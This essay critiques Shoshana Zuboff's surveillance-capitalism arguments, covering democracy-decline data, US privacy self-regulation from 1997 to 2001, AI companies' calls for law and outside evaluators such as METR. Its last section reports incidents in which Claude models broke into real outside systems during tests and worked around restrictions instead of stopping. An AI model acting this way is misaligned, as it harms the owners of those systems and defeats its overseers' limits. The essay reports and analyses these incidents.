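India crossed the line in 2017 and Indonesia in 2024. According to Worldometer, India had 17.8 per cent of the world's population in 2024 and Indonesia 3.5 per cent. Adding these shares back gives a rough idea of how much the two countries affect the total.

| Classification in 2024 | Share living in democracies | Fall since 2004 |
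|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's own | 28% | 23 points |
| India as a democracy | about 46% | about 5 points |
| India and Indonesia as democracies | about 49% | about 2 points |

India thus accounts for more than three quarters of the fall, and India and Indonesia together for about nine tenths. Indonesia's classification is uncertain by V-Dem's own standards, because its score is so close to the threshold that measurement error could have put it on the wrong side. V-Dem's researchers have had no such doubt about India since 2019. But according to Our World in Data's *Democracy*, other datasets, which also show that India has become less democratic, still class it as a democracy. According to the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), 45 per cent of the world's people lived in full or flawed democracies in 2025.

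V-Dem's scores for liberal democracy, which can fall even when no country is reclassified, still show a decline. The population-weighted average was back at its 1985 level in 2024, or its 1990 level without India. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) found that the share of people living in democracies had fallen further, to 26 per cent in 2025, when they placed Mexico just below the threshold for democracy. They still counted the United States as a democracy, but no longer as a liberal one.

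These figures cannot show what caused the fall. Surveillance capitalism grew throughout the period, but so did many other things, and a fall that comes mostly from one country is close to a single observation. The date of the fall also differs between versions of the data. In an older one, which Proto Thema (2021) published as a chart, the big drop came in 2019.

India also fits Zuboff's argument poorly. Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022) dates the start of India's democratic decline to 2008, when fewer than one Indian in ten used the internet. Surveillance capitalism may have sped up the decline later, but it is unlikely to have started it. Democracy also retreated in the 1930s and again in the 1960s and 1970s, before Google existed. Censoring the media, an old tactic, is the most common one among governments dismantling democracy today. Nord and colleagues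 found it in 32 of 44 such countries in 2025.

To support her causal claim, Zuboff would need to show that democracy weakened more in places with greater exposure to surveillance capitalism than in otherwise similar places. Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2021) made a similar comparison using mobile internet, which reached different regions of 116 countries at different times. Its arrival reduced people's confidence in their government where the internet was uncensored, and populist opposition parties gained votes in Europe. But confidence fell partly because people learned about real corruption, and knowing about it is arguably good for democracy. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They became less polarised on political issues but also knew less about the news.

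Both studies make it plausible that online services affect politics, for better and worse, but neither isolates the cause Zuboff has in mind. In the Doc Society talk, she blamed the economic interests behind the internet and algorithms, not the technologies themselves. Testing her theory would therefore require comparing, for example, a social network that sells targeted advertising with a similar one that does not. Even a result that supported her would be about the older business of social media rather than generative AI, since the largest drop in her figures came five years before ChatGPT.

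## Industry-led AI safety, self-regulation and abolition

Much of the work on the dangers of AI is industry-led, meaning the companies building the systems mainly set its aims, tests and limits. Zuboff has hardly discussed this work, but she has long objected to self-regulation, in which companies write and enforce their own rules in place of binding law. She objects because, in her view, the United States tried self-regulation with personal data, learned within three years that it had failed, and kept it anyway.

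### What happened between 1997 and 2001

Zuboff told her Canadian audience that President Clinton and Vice President Gore presented a paper on electronic commerce in 1997 whose first line was "the private sector must lead". She calls this "democratic self-evisceration". The paper, *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, says that the private sector "must continue to lead", and not in the first line. Her wording matches the White House's *Memorandum on Electronic Commerce* (1997), which Clinton sent to his departments the same day. The slip is trivial, and she is right that officials wanted self-regulation "wherever appropriate" and proposed to revise or eliminate laws that might hinder online trade.

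Zuboff leaves out the condition officials attached to self-regulation, which was that if industry could not protect privacy effectively, "we will reevaluate this policy". She also leaves out their call for clear and effective legal protection, backed by treaties, for copyright, patents and trademarks. That officials wanted laws to protect intellectual property online but relied on industry's promises for privacy supports Zuboff's argument better than the line she quotes. It may also help to explain why Americans now argue about AI training data mostly in copyright cases.

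The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, checked whether industry was keeping the promise. For *Privacy Online* (2000), FTC staff examined 335 randomly chosen commercial websites and 91 of the 100 busiest. They looked for notice of what a site collects, choice about further uses, access to one's own data, and security.

| Share of sites in 2000 | Random sample | Busiest sites |
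|---|---|---|
| Collected personal information | 97% | 99% |
| Posted any privacy disclosure | 88% | 100% |
| Met the standards for notice and choice | 41% | 60% |
| Followed all four principles, at least in part | 20% | 42% |
| Displayed the seal of a self-regulation programme | 8% | 45% |

In 1998, only 14 per cent of sites in a somewhat different sample had disclosed anything. Companies had quickly learned to publish privacy statements, but most had not adopted the protections those statements are supposed to describe.

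The commissioners voted three to two to ask Congress for a law. Their rule on choice would have applied when people gave a company data for one purpose and the company then used it for its own marketing, which is close to what Zuboff calls behavioural surplus. But she overstates their position when she says they announced that self-regulation "will not work" and had to stop. The majority wanted a law "in conjunction with continuing self-regulatory programs".

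Washington also had not agreed that a law was needed, although Zuboff suggested in Canada that it had and that only the details were left to settle. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the report "embarrassingly flawed". Clinton's commerce secretary questioned the need for new privacy laws, according to *FTC Calls for Federal Online Privacy Law*, a bulletin from the time by the law firm WilmerHale.

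Zuboff blames the attacks of 11 September 2001 for ending Washington's discussion of privacy. Within 24 hours, she said, people there were talking about "total information awareness" instead. She calls the resulting policy surveillance exceptionalism, in which a democracy uses private companies to make an exception to its own values and laws for the sake of national security. The US constitution limits what officials may search but does not bind companies in the same way, so intelligence agencies gain when companies collect the data first.

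The documents suggest a more ordinary cause for the failure of the FTC's proposal. Timothy Muris, President Bush's choice as chairman, took over in June 2001, and replacing one member was enough to overturn a three-to-two majority. In a speech on 4 October, he announced that the agency would enforce existing laws instead of seeking new ones. According to the FTC's summary, he said it was too soon to know whether anyone could write a workable law, and cited recent experience with the privacy notices that banks had to send out. He mentioned the September 11 attacks, according to CBS News' *A New Approach To Privacy* (2001), but said that national security was beyond the FTC's reach.

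Anthony (2001), one of the commissioners who had voted for a law, replied in *Statement of Commissioner Sheila Anthony on the Commissions Privacy Agenda* that the private sector as a whole "continues to fail to effectively self regulate". In Congress, Senator Ernest Hollings got an online privacy bill through committee in 2002, but the full Senate never voted on it.

The attacks may still have mattered, since politicians do not always give their real reasons. But surveillance exceptionalism seems to explain the failure of the 2000 proposal less well than it explains why later governments tolerated the companies' data collection, which their intelligence agencies had come to use.

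According to Yoder, Zuboff said at the Carr-Ryan panel in 2025 that every major American framework since 1997 had repeated the same formula about the private sector. "Every" is too strong. Congress passed a children's online privacy law in 1998, after the FTC had asked for one. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government, though Trump revoked the order in less than fifteen months.

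### Technology as the subject of a sentence

In her Doc Society talk, Zuboff told storytellers that technology "should never be the subject of a sentence", because it has no subjectivity. She said that it was not the internet that helped Trump, and that "AI is neither ethical nor evil". She thinks that people who talk otherwise help the companies, which protect their power by presenting technology as an inevitable force to which everyone must submit. Zuboff (2019) had already written in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* that capitalism hides in "the Trojan horse of technology" so that people attribute its excesses to machines.

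Nobody can follow this rule to the letter, and Zuboff doesn't. Near the start of the same talk, she says the internet "has turned into a surveillance prison", and in 2023 she said that ChatGPT had shocked people. A more serious problem is that the subject of her sentences is often capitalism, which she describes as hiding in a horse or being "deathly afraid" of law. An economic order has no more subjectivity than an algorithm. If the aim is to show who decides, "Google's managers decided" does so, unlike "surveillance capitalism requires". The sensible version of the rule is that anyone who describes a harm should name the people who could have acted otherwise.

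Zuboff seems never to have commented directly on the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI research, warnings that AI could cause human extinction, AI companies' safety policies, or alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. She may have mentioned these subjects in Justice Matters' *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2023), a 55-minute Harvard podcast, but its written description lists only broad topics.

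At the Canadian event, Jim Balsillie brought up existential risks, saying that nobody can quantify, define or time them. He said that talk of these risks, a six-month moratorium or a global agreement draws attention away from governing nearer harms. Zuboff, sitting beside him, neither agreed nor disagreed.

Zuboff might well agree. In the 2023 interview that The Irish Times reprinted, she called content moderation "quicksand", designed to keep critics busy while the companies carry on. In her 2022 paper, she complained that specialists treat harms with a common source as separate crises. She could easily say the same of AI safety, but she has not, and her theory does not require her to.

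Her rule can at least be applied to the best-known warning. *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (Bove, 2023) reports that in May 2023 more than 300 people, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, signed a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from A.I." to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement mentions no company, though several signatories ran companies that were building such systems. Zuboff's rule would change it to something like "Our companies are building systems that we may fail to control and that could kill everyone". This version is better and more alarming. It makes clear who is responsible for the risk but gives no reason to think the risk is small.

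Zuboff's suspicion of claims of inevitability doesn't clearly count against the warnings either. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, was still at Google when the pause letter came out, and he did not sign it. In May 2023, after leaving the company, he explained that if Americans stopped, "people in China wouldn't". He was arguing from inevitability, but his reason was rivalry between countries, not momentum in the technology, and he no longer had an employer to protect. The signatories assumed that developers can stop, which is what Zuboff wants the public to believe. On this point, the proposed moratorium is closer to her principles than Balsillie's dismissal of it.

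### Regulation and abolition

Zuboff distinguishes regulation, which limits a practice, from abolition, which ends it. In a 2023 interview, she said that an American's location is exposed 747 times a day and a European's 376 times, which she called better but "not nearly better enough". A regulator could count the lower European figure as a success, but an abolitionist would want it to be zero. In the 2022 paper, she argued that regulation cannot produce the desired outcomes when the processes are "innately catastrophic for democratic societies". She told Naughton in 2019 that demanding privacy from surveillance capitalists is like asking Henry Ford to make each Model T by hand.

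Yet she supports regulation as a step. She hoped that two European Union laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, would lead to something stronger. The first bans online platforms from using profiling to target advertisements at children. The second requires the largest companies to get people's consent before combining their data from different services. She welcomed the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, as "the first law to assert democratic governance over the application of AI". She also expected that, under Europe's laws, skilled inspectors would go into the companies "to lift the hood", because regulators need to see what happens inside.

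One clause of the AI Act comes close to abolition because it bans a method of collecting faces rather than limiting how many can be collected. Since February 2025, companies may not scrape faces indiscriminately from the internet or security camera footage to build facial recognition databases.

The effect of a wider ban on language models depends on how one reads Zuboff's demand. Yoder reports that at the Carr-Ryan panel she wanted to abolish the secret extraction of human data on a massive scale, along with the companies' claim to own what they extract. If the ban targets only secrecy, a company could comply by publishing what it collects. The AI Act already requires a public summary of training data, so such a ban would change little.

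If the offence is taking without permission, companies would have to stop copying the open web and train on text whose authors had agreed. This seems possible, but with drawbacks. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text and trained two models on it. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama models of the same size from 2023, but they were small, and the field had advanced a lot in those two years.

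An author's permission does not cover the people the author wrote about. Zuboff goes further and calls for laws that let societies decide "what becomes data in the first place", which would give the decision to legislatures rather than individual authors. A parliament could then, for example, allow training on public text for medical research but forbid it for advertising. Zuboff accepts that data and prediction could serve the common good, so abolition in her sense would not necessarily end language models.

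Lawmakers would also have to decide what to do about models that companies have already trained. In a small precedent from 2021, the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app developer, delete photos it had wrongly kept and the facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. The same order against the leading chatbots would destroy most of the industry's products.

A rule that applied only to future models would be gentler, but it would favour Google and Meta, the companies Zuboff most wants to weaken, because they can afford licences and have billions of users they can ask for consent. She has not explained how abolition would avoid this.

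### Companies that ask for law

Zuboff holds that the companies fear law most, which makes it odd that AI companies keep asking for it. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that there was not enough regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said he has always advocated regulation. When a television interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." Fortune also reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that favours AI regulation and opposes groups backed by OpenAI's investors.

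In August 2026, David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Anthropic has spent $20 million to get more regulation, which suggests that it doesn't simply fear law.

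But the laws these companies request are mostly about testing, dangerous abilities and disclosure. Some have asked the government not to restrict their use of data. In March 2025, OpenAI urged the White House to protect developers' freedom to train on copyrighted material, citing national security. This argument resembles surveillance exceptionalism, with China rather than terrorism as the threat. Zuboff's claim therefore holds in a narrower form, that the companies fear laws restricting the data they use as raw material.

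Others doubt the companies' sincerity altogether. In June 2026, days after filing to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the slowdown. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing". An honest warning and a self-serving one may use the same words, so it is more useful to look at which obligations the companies have accepted.

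Some AI safety rules are now binding. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A 2025 California law, which Anthropic endorsed, requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

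An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the federal government access to top models up to 30 days before release. This continues the formula of 1997, although the government's use of export controls against Anthropic the same month casts doubt on how voluntary the framework is.

The companies have also let in outside evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators, under which it can redact confidential information and request delays.

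METR's first results partly support both Zuboff and the companies. In November, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast the company's AI research was accelerating. Evaluators who can publish such a finding do more than improve a company's image. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the evidence could help other developers speed up, which may be a good reason, but readers cannot check it.

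The inspectors Zuboff hoped for in 2023 would have a legal right to enter, whereas METR enters by invitation. Voluntary oversight also covers only companies that agree to it, as the FTC found in 2000, when 8 per cent of ordinary websites carried a privacy seal. METR was measuring the pace of AI research, not investigating where the training data came from, so even complete access would not have addressed Zuboff's main complaint.

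### Models that entered real systems

Some AI safety failures have little to do with data extraction. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up error had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they did. Google and Meta confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

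Abolition would not have prevented this. A company could train a model entirely on licensed text, never sell an advertisement, and still make the same mistake. Zuboff can instead offer her rule about technology as the subject of a sentence.

The rule does clarify who is responsible. "Claude broke into a company" makes Claude sound like a person who committed a burglary. Zuboff would want people to say that Anthropic built a system capable of attacking computers, set it to attack, and failed to notice that the targets were real. The owners of those computers can sue Anthropic but not Claude. Regulators also need a description of what Anthropic did. According to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarised on 4 December, the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such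 tests, and that dispute is about what a company may do.

But the second description leaves out something engineers need to know, which is that a model with the same faulty connection would have done much less harm if it had stopped at the first sign of a real system. Repairing the connection is therefore not enough. Somebody also has to find out why these models carried on, and it is hard to ask that question without making the model the subject. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

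Plane crash investigators routinely report both that an engine failed and that the airline had skipped an inspection, and nobody thinks the first statement excuses the airline. Zuboff's rule would do damage if people used it to dismiss the statement about the engine. She still has reason to be wary of the word "recklessly", which people normally use for someone they can blame. Anthropic disclosed its own error in the set-up, but it also decided how much of what happened to attribute to the model.
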